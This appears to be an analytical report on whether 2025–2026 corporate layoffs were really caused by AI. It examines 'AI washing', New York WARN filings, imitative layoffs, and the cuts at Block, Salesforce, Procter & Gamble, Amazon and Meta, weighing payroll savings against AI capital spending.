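Clifford reports that the recent increase in layoffs came mainly from companies that gave reasons Goldman's analysts considered benign, such as restructuring driven by automation and new technology. Investors used to reward such announcements, but this time the companies' shares fell by an average of 2%, and by more where companies cited restructuring. The analysts attributed the fall to investors not believing the companies. The figure doesn't isolate the effect of citing AI, however, because the analysts' category also includes other reasons.

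In *90% of executives say AI hasn’t boosted productivity*, Mark Ma (2026), a business professor at the University of Pittsburgh, describes a study he and his colleagues did of hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs that American public companies made over five years. The average share-price response to the AI-related layoffs was close to zero. The response was negative or close to zero in more than half of the cases, so shares may still have risen at a good number of companies.

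*Most S&P 500 Companies That Cut Jobs For AI* (Briefs, 2026) summarises a count by the broadcaster CNBC of 23 large companies that had tied layoffs to AI. By 15 May 2026, shares in 13 of them were below their price on the day of the announcement, by about 25% on average. This is weak evidence, because 13 falls out of 23 would be ordinary if share prices moved at random. Prices also respond to many things besides a layoff over several months, and the summary does not compare these companies with the rest of the market.

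Ma's and Goldman's findings don't show that naming AI is useless to a company, because neither shows how investors would have responded to the same layoff if the company had given another reason. Suppose a retailer with falling sales would have lost 6% of its value by admitting why it was cutting jobs, but lost 2% by citing AI instead. The excuse would have worked, but a study of average returns would count it as a failure because the stock still fell.

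Managers may also be cutting jobs to raise the share price. Cappelli told Fortune that investors typically welcome layoffs, and he cited research on "phantom layoffs", which companies announce to lift their share price and never carry out. Investors have mostly stopped rewarding layoffs, but executives who learned years ago to expect a reward might not have noticed the change.

### What employers told New York State

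New York offers an unusual chance to compare what companies tell investors with what they tell a government. Under the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act, businesses there with 50 or more employees must file a notice before large layoffs. They usually have to give 90 days' warning, according to Gutstein and Uddin (2025). A layoff counts if it affects at least 250 full-time employees, or at least 25 if they make up a third of the people at the site.

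In January 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul told the state's labour department to collect information about automation. In March the department began requiring employers to tick a box if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to their layoffs, and to name the technology. The National Law Review reports that over 160 companies filed notices in a little more than a year, and none gave AI or automation as a cause.

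Taken at face value, this is strong evidence against replacement. If technology had contributed to the layoffs at one company in 50, and every company had answered honestly, the chance of 160 blank boxes would be about 4%. So either technology contributed to very few of these layoffs or some employers left the box blank when they should have ticked it.

Companies have good reasons to leave the box blank. Briefly's *No Company Has Admitted to Replacing Workers With AI in New York* notes that a company can harm its reputation by saying it is replacing workers with AI, and that it is hard to trace a layoff to a technology when companies can take decades to reorganise around it. A company that ticks the box is also asked which technology was involved, and may get a call from a reporter or a union. It faces no consequences for leaving the box blank unless somebody can prove that the answer was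 wrong.

The two statements also cover different things. A New York notice concerns particular jobs at a particular site, and its question is about what contributed to their loss. On an earnings call, executives can discuss the whole company and its future with investors, and American securities law gives their forecasts some protection if suitable warnings come with them. A manager who says on the call that AI will allow a smaller workforce and then leaves the box blank may be telling the truth both times. That would be consistent with an anticipatory cut, since the company could not yet have automated the jobs with technology it had not installed. An employer that cut jobs to fund AI would probably leave the box blank as well.

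The notices are therefore strongest as evidence against companies that say AI is already doing the work of the people they are dismissing in New York. Such a company would have to explain why it gave investors and the state different accounts.

### Companies copying one another

A company may also cut jobs because its competitors have. This differs from AI washing because managers who copy others may sincerely believe what they say about AI.

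Hassabis gave this explanation in remarks that IBTimes UK reported in June. He spoke of "imitative behaviour" and called the trend "super worrying". The article paraphrases him as saying that companies were responding to their competitors out of a fear of missing out, without working out for themselves how AI should fit into their business. IBTimes UK places the remarks at "a recent Google I/O event". That could have been the main conference, which fell on the day of the WIRED interview, or one of the smaller I/O events that Google holds elsewhere afterwards. If it was the main conference, only the report dates from June, and he criticised the companies' strategy and doubted their explanation on the same day.

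The theory behind this comes from *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), in which the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organisations in the same field become so alike, even when this doesn't make them more efficient. They described three kinds of pressure. Organisations on which a company depends, such as governments or large funders, can push it to conform. Managers who trained at the same schools and share professional networks tend to choose the same solutions. And when managers face an uncertain future or don't understand a technology well, they copy organisations that seem successful. AI in 2026 fits the last description closely, and shareholders who ask why a rival manages with fewer people apply some of the first kind of pressure.

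Jeffrey Pfeffer, a professor of organisational behaviour at Stanford, called the technology layoffs of autumn 2022 a case of social contagion in an interview with the university's news service that December. He conceded that Meta had probably hired too many people, but said it had plenty of money, and he thought it was cutting jobs because other companies were. He also used the phrase "imitative behavior", so Hassabis may have been drawing on him. OpenAI had released ChatGPT only days before the interview, so the copying Pfeffer described began before companies had this kind of AI to blame.

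Copying other companies' layoffs can be sensible for the manager even if it is bad for the company. A chief executive who wrongly cuts 10% of staff when everyone else does is less likely to be fired than one who wrongly refuses to, because the rest of the industry made the same mistake.

It is hard to prove that companies are copying each other's layoffs. Companies in the same industry face the same interest rates and can buy the same AI tools, so they might all cut jobs in the same month independently. Better evidence would be a company that cut jobs soon after its closest rivals did, even though its debts, sales and use of AI had not changed. Hassabis gave no such example in the remarks IBTimes UK quoted.

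### Who gains from which story

Hassabis suspected that people who predict mass job loss might be trying to raise money. Cappelli similarly complains that AI vendors push claims about new tools without considering what the tools cost, what else has to change to make them work and whether anyone needs them. But people who deny that AI is causing job losses often have something to gain too.

Huang sells the chips that most AI runs on. Jason Ma (2026), a journalist at Fortune, reported that weeks before the CNA interview Huang had said that warnings of an AI apocalypse, though well meant, would backfire. Huang has reason to worry about public opinion. Mark Ma cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which half of Americans feared that AI could put someone in their household out of work, and frightened voters may oppose data centres full of Nvidia's chips. Huang's argument about timing also partly promotes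 AI, because it includes the claim that AI has now become useful.

The White House has taken the same side. According to *הבית הלבן מאשים* (2026), an article on the Israeli news site Walla, President Trump's science and technology adviser said in August that some companies were blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. He said they did so because the press preferred that explanation and it might help the share price. The administration wants the AI industry to grow and would rather voters didn't blame the industry for unemployment. Australian unions may find it easier to win public support against sending jobs to India than against a new technology.

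Academics have less money at stake, but they have positions to defend. Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis that AI is a "normal technology" leads them to expect slow change, and they publish on a website named after it. Cappelli has made a series of podcasts with Accenture, which profits when companies decide that adopting AI is difficult and they need help.

People who sell AI disagree about whether it is destroying jobs, so knowing that someone sells it doesn't help much in deciding whether to believe them. A statement against the speaker's interest is more credible. Altman's reported remark about AI washing may be an example, because it suggests that his products were replacing fewer people than his customers claimed. But he also benefits if the public stops blaming those products for layoffs.

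### Excuse, mistake or several causes

An employer who uses AI as an excuse knows that the layoff would have happened without it, while one who is sincerely mistaken expects AI to take over the work. A year later, the two companies may look identical, each with too few people and an AI system that can't do the laid-off workers' jobs.

Much of the sceptics' evidence is also consistent with honest misjudgement. Kapoor told NPR that, according to analysts, nine out of ten companies preparing for AI-driven layoffs had no AI application ready to do the work. He also cited surveys of executives in which cuts made because of AI were mostly based on what it might do later. These findings suggest that companies are cutting jobs in anticipation of AI, which supports Hassabis's complaint that managers misunderstand what is coming at least as well as it supports a charge of dishonesty. Cappelli's remark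 that companies are "just hoping" also describes a forecast, even if he thinks they publicise it to please investors.

Telling an excuse from a mistake requires knowing what managers believed before they announced the cuts. They were probably sincere if they had tested an AI system on the work, chosen the jobs according to the results and planned how the remaining staff would use it, but probably not if the finance department had set a savings target first and somebody added AI to the press release afterwards. Companies seldom publish records of such decisions, but it is easier to see where the work goes. Offshoring is awkward for an employer that blames AI, because a company that has already hired people abroad to do the same job can't have expected AI to do it alone.

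A company can also have several real reasons at once. For example, an invented travel agency's interest payments have risen so much that it would have had to cut 100 jobs across all its departments anyway. It has also installed an AI system that answers half of its customers' emails. It cuts 150 jobs, most of them in customer support. Debt accounts for 100 of the cuts, and AI accounts for the other 50 and for the concentration in customer support. The agency would mislead people about two thirds of the layoffs if it named only AI, and a critic who called all of them AI washing would be wrong about the other third.

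Some of Goldman's own research suggests that AI is more than an excuse. Walker, an economist there, found that companies that had discussed AI in connection with their workforce cut job openings more sharply in 2025 than other companies did, as Fortune (2025) reported. He found no relationship between exposure to AI and jobs across the economy as a whole. Cutting job openings attracts far less attention than layoffs do, so a company has little reason to do it for show. However, a company short of money might both hire less and talk more about AI. To separate the effect of AI from that of money trouble, Walker would have to compare companies with similar debts and profits, only some of which had talked about AI.

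## The case that AI lets companies run with fewer people

Some executives say plainly that they need fewer employees because of AI. Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, has argued this at the greatest length and acted on it more drastically than most.

### Block

On 26 February 2026 Dorsey announced that Block would shrink from over 10,000 people to just under 6,000. In Block's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter*, he wrote that a much smaller team using the company's AI tools "can do more and do it better". He predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year.

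Amrita Ahuja, Block's chief financial officer, described the company's use of AI in an interview for Estrada's *Block’s CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months* (2026). Block had built an AI agent called Goose that drafts emails and automates routine work. Ahuja said productivity per engineer had risen 40% since September. A model for judging lending risk, which used to take a full quarter to build, had taken a fraction of that time.

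These gains are smaller than the layoffs would require. For 6,000 people to do the work of 10,000, each has to produce about 67% more, and the 40% figure covers only engineers. Ahuja acknowledged that the remaining staff would carry more work in the near term. So unless Block could stop doing much of the work, it was partly replacing people with AI and partly cutting jobs in anticipation of better tools.

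Dorsey said he arrived at the number after he and other leaders tried the latest AI tools over the winter holidays and became convinced that Block had to change. They asked how few people it would need to keep its services running, satisfy regulators, and deliver the growth it had promised investors while rebuilding itself around AI. According to Burleigh's *Twitter cofounder Jack Dorsey breaks down his thought process* (2026), they went from exploring the idea to carrying it out in about three weeks. Ahuja called it "a two-year journey". Block had been using Goose for about 18 months, so both accounts are partly right, but three weeks is not long to work out which of 10,000 jobs the newest tools can do. The leaders kept some spare staff in case they made mistakes, "which we did", Dorsey said. By mid-March Block had rehired about four people, one of whom blamed a "clerical error" for the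 layoff, according to Business Today's *Jack Dorsey-led Block rehires a few laid-off employees* (2026).

Critics suspected Block of AI washing. Dorsey conceded that Block had hired too many people during the pandemic, partly by running separate organisations for Square, its business for merchants, and Cash App, its consumer app. He said the company had corrected this in 2024. Ahuja told sceptics to "look at the data". Gross profit per employee had stayed at about $500,000 while Block was hiring fast, then reached $1 million in 2025. It would be about $2 million in 2026 if the company met its targets.

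Most of that last increase in gross profit per employee comes from having fewer employees. Block expected $12.2 billion of gross profit in 2026, which is about $1.2 million per person with 10,000 employees and $2 million with 6,000. The figure would double in much the same way whether AI had taken over the departed employees' work or that work had never been needed.

Block's shares rose almost 20%, Estrada reports, though the company had also announced a 24% rise in quarterly gross profit and raised its forecast for the year.

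Block's business has kept growing since. In the third quarter of 2026, gross profit was 22% higher than a year earlier. Adjusted operating income rose from $480 million to $923 million, according to Shaju and Srivastava's *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth* (2026). *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, reported that spending on product development fell by 11%. In August, Dorsey said that Block was developing and releasing products faster than before the layoffs, as Adams wrote in *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services* (2026).

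24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) credits the rise in Block's operating income almost entirely to Cash App's lending. New consumer loans grew by 40%, while losses on loans and other money owed to Block grew by about two thirds. This probably gives the layoffs too little credit. Block expects them to save $800 million to $900 million a year, according to Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*. That is $200 million to $225 million a quarter, or about half of the rise in operating income. But the saving comes from paying fewer people, and it doesn't show how much of the former employees' work AI now does.

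On 4 November, the day after it published those results, Block told more employees that it was eliminating their jobs. The cuts were in customer operations, risk operations, and learning and content, and Block did not disclose how many people they affected. Baller Alert, citing Business Insider, reports that the notice referred to "using better tools to handle routine tasks" but did not mention AI by name. In February, Dorsey had defended making one deep cut by arguing that repeated rounds destroy morale and trust. But his own reasoning made another round likely, because if AI tools improve every week, as he wrote to shareholders, Block needs fewer and fewer people to run it.

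### Salesforce

Marc Benioff's claim about the software company Salesforce was narrower and easier to check. On a podcast in late August 2025, he said he had cut customer support from 9,000 people to about 5,000 "because I need less heads". The company's AI agents had held about 1.5 million conversations with customers, about as many as its human staff over the same period. Customers were about equally satisfied with both, he said in remarks quoted by ITPro's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says the company has cut 4,000 customer support*.

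AI handled half of Salesforce's support conversations, and the number of support jobs fell by a similar share, 44%, so AI appears to have replaced those workers. But it may well have taken the easier half of the conversations. Support costs had fallen by only 17% since the start of the year, according to Shein's *Salesforce ‘Needs Less Heads,’ So It Cut 4,000 Jobs* (2025). Some of the cuts may have come too late to affect that figure, and the AI agents cost money to run.

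The 4,000 people may not all have left Salesforce. Martin reported in *Half of Salesforce’s 9,000 Customer Support Agents Could be “Redeployed”* that Benioff had earlier said about half of the 9,000 could move into other roles, such as finding new sales prospects. His later figures counted jobs in support, a number that falls whether someone moves to sales or loses their job.

The market's response is hard to isolate because Salesforce published quarterly results a few days after the podcast. Its shares then fell, but investors were also reacting to a disappointing sales forecast.

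Both men run companies that sell AI products. Benioff called Salesforce "customer zero" for the support product it offers to other companies. Block has begun selling its internal AI tools through a platform called Builderlab, and expected its first direct revenue from AI tools in the last quarter of 2026. A large layoff advertises such products, though buyers would presumably want evidence that they work.

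### Cuts outside technology

Procter & Gamble (P&G), which makes household goods, plans job cuts that rely on automation more generally. On 19 November 2026, its chief product supply officer, Luc Reynaert, told investors that P&G would cut 20% to 30% of its product-supply jobs by 2030, including contractors. He said the supply chain was becoming more automated and that success "heavily depends on a workforce with the skills" to use the technology, according to Morningstar's *P&G to Cut Up to 30% of Product-Supply Workers Amid Automation Push* (2026). The quoted remarks do not mention AI, and much of the automation in factories and warehouses uses little or none.

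P&G had previously said it employed 52,000 people in these areas, across 35 countries, according to the Austrian outlet trend.at's *Procter & Gamble will bis 2030 durch Jobabbau 10 Mrd. sparen* (2026). That means the plan would remove roughly 10,400 to 15,600 jobs. Business Quarter's *P&G targets major manufacturing workforce reductions* (2026) reported that the plan was part of a programme to save up to $10 billion over four financial years. P&G was still growing, with sales up 4% in the latest quarter, excluding acquisitions and currency movements.

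P&G's plan is also slower than Block's. Cutting 20% to 30% of the workforce over about four years means losing 5% to 9% each year, and P&G could do much of that by not replacing people who leave.

Insurers announced 5,711 job cuts in the United States in November, the most in any month on record, according to Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026), a monthly count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, attributed November's rise in cuts across all industries to economic conditions and to companies "reorganizing around automation and AI". He did not say how much each contributed or which explained the cuts at insurers.

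The same report probably counts the upper end of P&G's worldwide plan for 2030 as cuts announced in Ohio in a single month. It lists 16,807 cuts in consumer products for November and 15,790 in Ohio, where P&G has its headquarters. The upper end of the plan is close to the Ohio figure, since 30% of 52,000 is 15,600.

### The argument in steps

The case for running a company with fewer people has four steps:

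1. AI does part of the work, so each employee can produce more.
2. A smaller team spends less time on coordination, so each person's output rises further.
3. Customers do not want that much more of the product, so the company has no profitable use for everyone.
4. A competitor that cuts its staff can charge less, so other companies have to cut theirs or lose customers.

Smaller teams spend less time on coordination, which can considerably reduce the productivity gain they need from AI to match larger ones. Ten people form 45 pairs, while six form only 15. If every pair spends an hour a week keeping each other informed, each person in the larger team spends nine hours of a 40-hour week on this, leaving the team 310 hours for other work. In the smaller team, each person spends five hours, leaving 210. The six can match the ten if AI makes them 48% more productive in those hours. Without the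 saving in coordination, they would need a gain of 67%. Block's reported 40% gain for engineers is well short of 67% but fairly close to 48%.

Dorsey wants AI to take over much of the coordination as well. He set out the idea in *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*, written with Roelof Botha, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia who sits on Block's board. They start from the observation that one person can manage only about three to eight others. A company of thousands therefore needs layers of managers to pass information up and down, and every layer slows it. Block's employees work remotely and leave records of their decisions, code and plans. AI could use these records to track what each team is building and what is holding it up, so staff could act without waiting for a manager to tell them.

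The company would need no permanent middle managers. Specialists would build and run its systems. Other employees would each take charge of a problem, such as merchants leaving Square, for perhaps 90 days. "Player-coaches" would help colleagues develop while still writing code or designing products.

Even if this works, it can't account for all of Block's layoffs. About one employee in eight is a manager when each manages eight people, and one in three when each manages three, but Block cut two in five of its employees. Dorsey and Botha also concede that earlier experiments with flatter companies ran into trouble. Spotify, for example, moved back towards conventional management as it grew. They expect parts of their own plan to "break before they work". Meta, too, has said that smaller teams will make it more productive, and Andy Jassy told Amazon's staff in 2025 that he expected AI to shrink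 its corporate workforce.

Hassabis rejects the step about demand, at least for a company like Google. He accepts that AI makes engineers more productive, and supposed a far larger gain than Block reported. But while Dorsey asked how few people could deliver the growth he had already promised investors, Hassabis asks how much more his existing staff could build.

Deciding between them in Block's case would require knowing what the 4,000 people would have achieved had they stayed. The expected savings are $200,000 to $225,000 a year per job, so keeping the staff would have been worthwhile if each person could add more than that to profit. Block made about $1 million of gross profit per employee in 2025, but that average doesn't show how much profit would be lost with fewer employees. A payments app with 200 designers might earn almost as much with 150. For a whole industry, the answer depends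 on the elasticity of demand.

Dorsey also argues from competition. He wrote that he would rather change Block on his own terms than "be forced into it reactively". In a hypothetical case, two firms each sell payroll software for $100 a month and spend $90 a month per customer. One cuts its staff, lowers its costs to $70 and charges $80. The other must then match that price at a loss or lose customers, unless its larger staff has made its product worth $20 a month more. The threat from a leaner competitor therefore depends on whether extra work can still produce something customers will pay for, which Hassabis and Dorsey disagree about.

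Dorsey and Botha are closer to Hassabis on this than one might expect from the layoffs. They write that a company without a deep understanding of its customers can use AI only to cut costs, and that it will improve its margins for a few quarters and then "get absorbed by something smarter".

### Why support differs from software

The argument for smaller teams works best in customer support, because the number of requests is limited. People contact support when something breaks or confuses them, and the company would prefer that they never had to. If customers send 10,000 requests a month and each employee can answer 500, the company needs 20 people. If AI answers half, the company needs 10. Quicker answers might encourage customers to ask more often, but even with 20% more requests, the company would need only 12.

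In sales, by contrast, Salesforce had more work than its staff could do. Benioff said the company had failed to call back more than 100 million potential customers over 26 years because it lacked the staff. AI agents were now working through about 10,000 a week, according to TechRadar's *Salesforce CEO says it cut 4,000 support jobs*. At that rate the backlog would take around 190 years to clear, so there was plenty of work for former support staff. It is less clear whether paying them to do it was worthwhile, since people who enquired about software as long ago as 2005 have probably bought it elsewhere.

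Customer support is also easier than software engineering to hand over to AI in pieces. One customer's problem rarely depends on another's, the company can ask each customer for a rating, and an AI agent that can't solve a problem can pass the conversation to a person. In software, a change to a payments system may cause a fault elsewhere months later, so someone has to understand how the parts fit together.

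Software engineering includes both work that has a natural limit and work that doesn't. Dorsey asked how many people Block needed to keep its services running and satisfy its regulators. That work is limited, because a service can't run more than 100% of the time and a company earns nothing extra by complying with the same rule twice. Creating new products has no such limit, and it includes both of Hassabis's examples, drug discovery and game design. An engineering team that mostly maintains old systems may therefore be closer to a support department than to the teams Hassabis had in mind. Block's later decisions roughly follow this division. Ahuja expected the company to keep hiring in sales and AI engineering, while the November layoffs included customer and risk operations.

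### The forecasts and Manyika's bet

Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft have made much broader forecasts about office work. In May 2025, Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He stood by the forecast at Davos in January 2026.

Suleyman gave a shorter deadline. In February 2026 he told the Financial Times that "most of those tasks will be fully automated" within 12 to 18 months, or between February and August 2027. He was referring to the computer work of people such as lawyers, accountants and project managers. Later accounts made his forecast stronger. Fortune (2026) described it as a warning of widespread job displacement, and Casey Newton put it to Manyika as a prediction about all white-collar work. But Suleyman was talking about tasks, and a lawyer may still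 have clients to advise after AI takes over the drafting.

When Manyika offered his bet against such forecasts, he told Platformer that some of them, made two years earlier, had said "50% of jobs would be wiped out" in two years. "Well, two years is up", he said. He did not say whose forecast he meant. If he meant Amodei's, he misstated it. Amodei had spoken to Axios only a year earlier, allowed up to five years, and limited his forecast to entry-level white-collar jobs.

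The bet is almost meaningless as a test of Amodei's view, because Manyika could win easily even in a year when Amodei's forecast came true in full. Half of all jobs in the United States would be about 80 million, while unemployment of 20%, the worst that Amodei suggested, would mean about 34 million people out of work.

His argument about whole occupations was better. He said fewer than 10% of them consist almost entirely of tasks that AI could automate, and labour economists mostly disagree about whether the share will be nearer 2% or 10% over the next decade. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will soon do everything an accountant or a project manager does. But it does not limit job losses, because an employer can need far fewer people in an occupation that AI cannot fully automate. Salesforce, for example, still employs people in customer support, but by Benioff's count it needed 4,000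 fewer of them.

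## What drove the cuts at Amazon and Meta

Between October 2025 and April 2026, Amazon and Meta announced layoffs of about 38,000 people while rapidly increasing their spending on AI. Amazon's executives cited bureaucracy, and Meta's cited the need to pay for other investments. Neither company said, when announcing the layoffs, that AI had taken over the work of the people it was dismissing. However, in August 2026 Reuters uncovered an unpublished Meta plan to give much of its employees' daily work to AI agents.

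### Amazon's explanations

On 17 June 2025 Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, sent employees a memo about generative AI. He wrote that Amazon would need fewer people in some existing jobs and more in other kinds of jobs. He said the net effect was hard to know, but he expected the corporate workforce to shrink over the next few years (Fortune, 2025).

On 28 October Beth Galetti, the senior vice president in charge of personnel, told staff that Amazon would eliminate about 14,000 corporate roles, or about 4% of its corporate staff. The company had about 350,000 corporate employees and 1.56 million in all, according to Fortune (2025). In her message, which Amazon published, Galetti described the layoffs as part of a campaign Jassy had set out the year before to remove layers of management. She mentioned AI only near the end, when she explained why a company that was doing well would cut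 jobs. She wrote that AI was "enabling companies to innovate much faster than ever before" and that Amazon needed to be "organized more leanly" to move quickly.

Galetti argued that AI speeds up the whole market, and that a company with many layers of managers is too slow to keep up. She did not claim that AI was doing the work of the 14,000, or that it soon would. Her reasoning is closest to that of an anticipatory cut, because it depends on a belief about where AI is heading. But it could be right even if AI never did any Amazon manager's job.

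Two days later, on a call with investors, Jassy played down even that connection. He said the layoffs were "not really financially driven" and "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least". *CEO Andy Jassy says Amazon’s 14,000 layoffs weren’t about cutting costs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports the reason he gave instead: "It's culture." He said Amazon had grown so fast for several years that it ended up with many more people and layers. According to CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results*, he said this can weaken employees' sense of ownership without anyone realising it.

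On 28 January 2026 Galetti announced about 16,000 more cuts. In her message, published by Amazon (2026), she wrote that many teams had settled their changes in October and the others had only now finished. She did not mention AI. She wrote that announcing broad cuts every few months was "not our plan", though every team would keep making adjustments. In October she had told staff to expect Amazon to find more layers to remove in 2026, so the two announcements look like one reorganisation in two parts. Together they covered about 9% of corporate staff. CIO Africa reported that the day before the January announcement, Amazon had unsettled thousands of workers by mistakenly sending some of them an email that referred to "Project Dawn", apparently its name for the layoffs.

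### Which kind of layoff Amazon made

Taken literally, Jassy's two statements are consistent. In June he made a forecast about the next few years, and in October he said that AI was not yet the reason for the cuts. But Amazon cut 14,000 jobs only four months after he predicted a smaller workforce, so he could expect people to connect the two. The Reuters story on the October layoffs, republished by Zawya, presented them as an early look at what AI might do to workforces, but also reported that Amazon was correcting for overhiring during the pandemic. By January, CIO Africa wrote that Amazon itself had partly blamed AI in October, which overstates what Galetti and Jassy said.

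AI washing is a poor description of what Amazon did, because the term applies only when a company blames AI for its cuts. Jassy could have done so by pointing to his own June memo, but he told investors, who supposedly want to hear that excuse, that AI was not the reason. Amazon also sells AI through its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), so claiming that AI had replaced 14,000 of its own employees would have been good advertising, which makes his denial more believable than most. He did have some reason to play AI down, since Amazon wanted its remaining staff to use the tools without fearing for their jobs.

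Amazon's workforce doubled during the pandemic, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Amazon cuts about 16,000 corporate jobs in the latest round of layoffs*. The company had already cut 27,000 jobs by early 2023, and in the three years since it could have shrunk further by not replacing people who left. Jassy's "culture" explanation partly explains why Amazon made layoffs instead, because he was complaining about layers of management as well as numbers. The people who leave voluntarily are not all middle managers, so waiting for them to go does not make the company flatter.

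But Amazon's October layoffs also hit software engineers and applied scientists, according to CRN's *Amazon Layoffs*, and dismissing an engineer who manages nobody does not remove a layer of management. Some of those engineers may have worked on projects that Amazon no longer wanted. Galetti wrote in October that Amazon was also "shifting resources" towards its "biggest bets", which suggests that money mattered more than Jassy acknowledged.

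AI is the most expensive of those bets. Amazon expected its capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, to reach about $125 billion in 2025. A few days after the January layoffs, it told investors that it would spend about $200 billion in 2026, naming AI, chips, robotics and satellites among the opportunities. *Amazon postQ* (Sapariya, Ambhore and Savla, 2026) reported that Amazon had raised the figure to about $220 billion by August, when AWS was growing at its fastest pace in more than four years. This does not prove that Amazon cut jobs to fund AI. Its quarterly profit had risen by nearly 40% shortly before the January layoffs, so it was not short of money, though a profitable company can still decide to spend less on managers and more on chips.

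Amazon has offered no evidence that AI replaced the workers it laid off. Some of the layoffs may have been made in anticipation of what AI would be able to do, since managers who had read Jassy's memo in June were deciding a few months later which roles they could do without. On the public evidence, though, Amazon was mainly undoing the effects of its rapid growth and perhaps freeing some money for AI. If so, Hassabis's remark about companies that replace engineers with AI hardly applies to Amazon, even though headlines named it as one of his targets.

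### What Meta announced

Meta's public explanation was more openly about money. On 23 April 2026 Janelle Gale, its chief people officer, told staff that the company would lay off about 8,000 people on 20 May and close 6,000 jobs it had been planning to fill. She gave efficiency and the need to "offset the other investments" as the reasons, and called the decision "not an easy tradeoff". Gale did not mention AI in giving those reasons, but OPB noted that Meta had forecast up to $135 billion of capital expenditure for the year, almost twice its 2025 spending.

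Hiring during the pandemic explains little of Meta's cuts. Meta had 86,482 employees at the end of 2022 and 67,317 a year later, according to HRD's *Meta to cut 10% of its workforce as Zuckerberg redirects billions*, so it had already made a large correction. It then grew to 78,865 by the end of 2025. Tronco (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta bet that AI would shrink its management ranks*, gives 75,472 for the end of June 2026, which still included about 8,000 people affected by the May layoffs. Without them, Meta had about 67,500 employees, almost exactly as many as at the end of 2023, so it had in effect reversed two years of hiring that took place well after the pandemic.

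Meta's business was growing, with revenue up 22% in 2025 to $201 billion. The company had recently lost two court cases over harm to children, but the penalties OPB lists come to at most $381 million, about 0.2% of that revenue. The 8,000 layoffs were also separate from about 700 in April at Reality Labs, Meta's virtual reality division, which Meta made because it was retreating from the metaverse, the virtual world Mark Zuckerberg had renamed the company after.

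On 18 May, two days before the layoffs, Gale announced that 7,000 employees would move to new groups working on AI products such as agents and apps. Together with the 8,000 layoffs, the moves affected about 15,000 people, roughly a fifth of the workforce. Bloomberg reported that the new structure would be "flatter". Many of the engineers ended up producing training data for Meta's AI models. *Why is Meta destroying its engineering organization?* (Orosz, 2026) accuses the company's leaders of demolishing a successful engineering culture.

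The transfers make it harder to explain the cuts simply as AI replacing workers. Meta was dismissing some staff while finding new work for nearly as many others, and the new work existed because AI models need data and engineers. If AI could already do the previous jobs of the 7,000 people transferred, moving them would not have hurt their old teams.

### Payroll savings and capital expenditure

Bank of America estimated that Meta's restructuring could save $7 billion to $8 billion a year, HRD reported. Dividing that by the 8,000 people laid off gives $875,000 to $1 million per person, which seems too much even for Meta. Dividing it by 14,000, to include the open jobs that Meta closed, gives $500,000 to about $570,000 per job, so the bank probably counted both. Closing an open job avoids a future cost but doesn't reduce current spending.

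The table below compares the savings with capital expenditure for 2026. The savings are calculated assuming that each job costs either $300,000 or $500,000 a year in pay, shares and benefits. For Meta's capital expenditure, the table uses the minimum of $130 billion that Reuters reported in August.

| | Meta, people laid off | Meta, including open jobs | Amazon, both rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 8,000 | 14,000 | 30,000 |
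| Annual saving at $300,000 a job | $2.4 billion | $4.2 billion | $9 billion |
| Annual saving at $500,000 a job | $4 billion | $7 billion | $15 billion |
| Capital expenditure in 2026 | $130 billion | $130 billion | $220 billion |
| Saving as a share of capital expenditure | 2–3% | 3–5% | 4–7% |

The layoffs could pay for only a small part of the AI spending. Meta's capital expenditure was due to rise by at least $58 billion, from $72.2 billion in 2025. If each job cut saved about $536,000, the middle of Bank of America's range, Meta would have had to cut 108,000 jobs to cover that increase, but it had fewer than 79,000 employees. Amazon added $20 billion to its 2026 spending forecast between the January layoffs and August, more than all 30,000 of its job cuts would save in a year.

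The $7 billion in savings could still matter to Meta's managers because the company may have little cash to spare. In 2025 it had $43.6 billion left after capital expenditure. For 2026, analysts expected AI infrastructure to use up all the cash its business brought in, according to Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI*.

The savings look even larger when compared with what Meta deducts from its profits. A company deducts pay from profit in the year it pays it, but spreads the cost of a data centre over the years it uses the building and the chips. If Meta spreads $130 billion evenly over six years, it deducts about $21.7 billion a year. An annual saving of $7.5 billion offsets about a third of that. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, had told investors in January that operating income would be higher in 2026 than in 2025 despite the AI spending, and lower payroll costs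 would help Meta meet that forecast. Meta would save less in 2026 itself, because the layoffs came in late May and it had to pay severance.

This makes it believable that Meta cut jobs to fund AI, as Gale more or less said herself. One round of layoffs might not be enough, though. If Meta spends another $130 billion in 2027, it will have to deduct a further $21.7 billion a year, while the saving from the May layoffs will stay the same.

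TechSpot reported that Meta intended to use part of the savings from its layoffs to offer very large pay packages to top AI engineers.

### Project OT

Gale's memo left out a good deal. In August, Katie Paul of Reuters described a programme called Project OT (Organisation Transformation) in her investigation *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026). According to Stan (2026), in *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months*, she used scores of internal documents, posts and recordings and interviewed more than 20 people who knew the company.

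The project grew out of experiments that had little to do with layoffs. In 2025 Meta executives visited Asia and admired how AI start-ups there were organised. Ime Archibong, a vice president of product management, set up five "tech pods", each with two or three engineers and a designer. The pods used AI tools to build prototypes in four weeks, whereas teams had previously planned six months at a time. Archibong wrote that the tools would let Meta "explore more ideas with less cost and higher fidelity", according to Arise News' *Meta’s AI Workforce Revolution Falters As Zuckerberg Scraps Second Layoff Wave*. This is very close to what Hassabis recommends.

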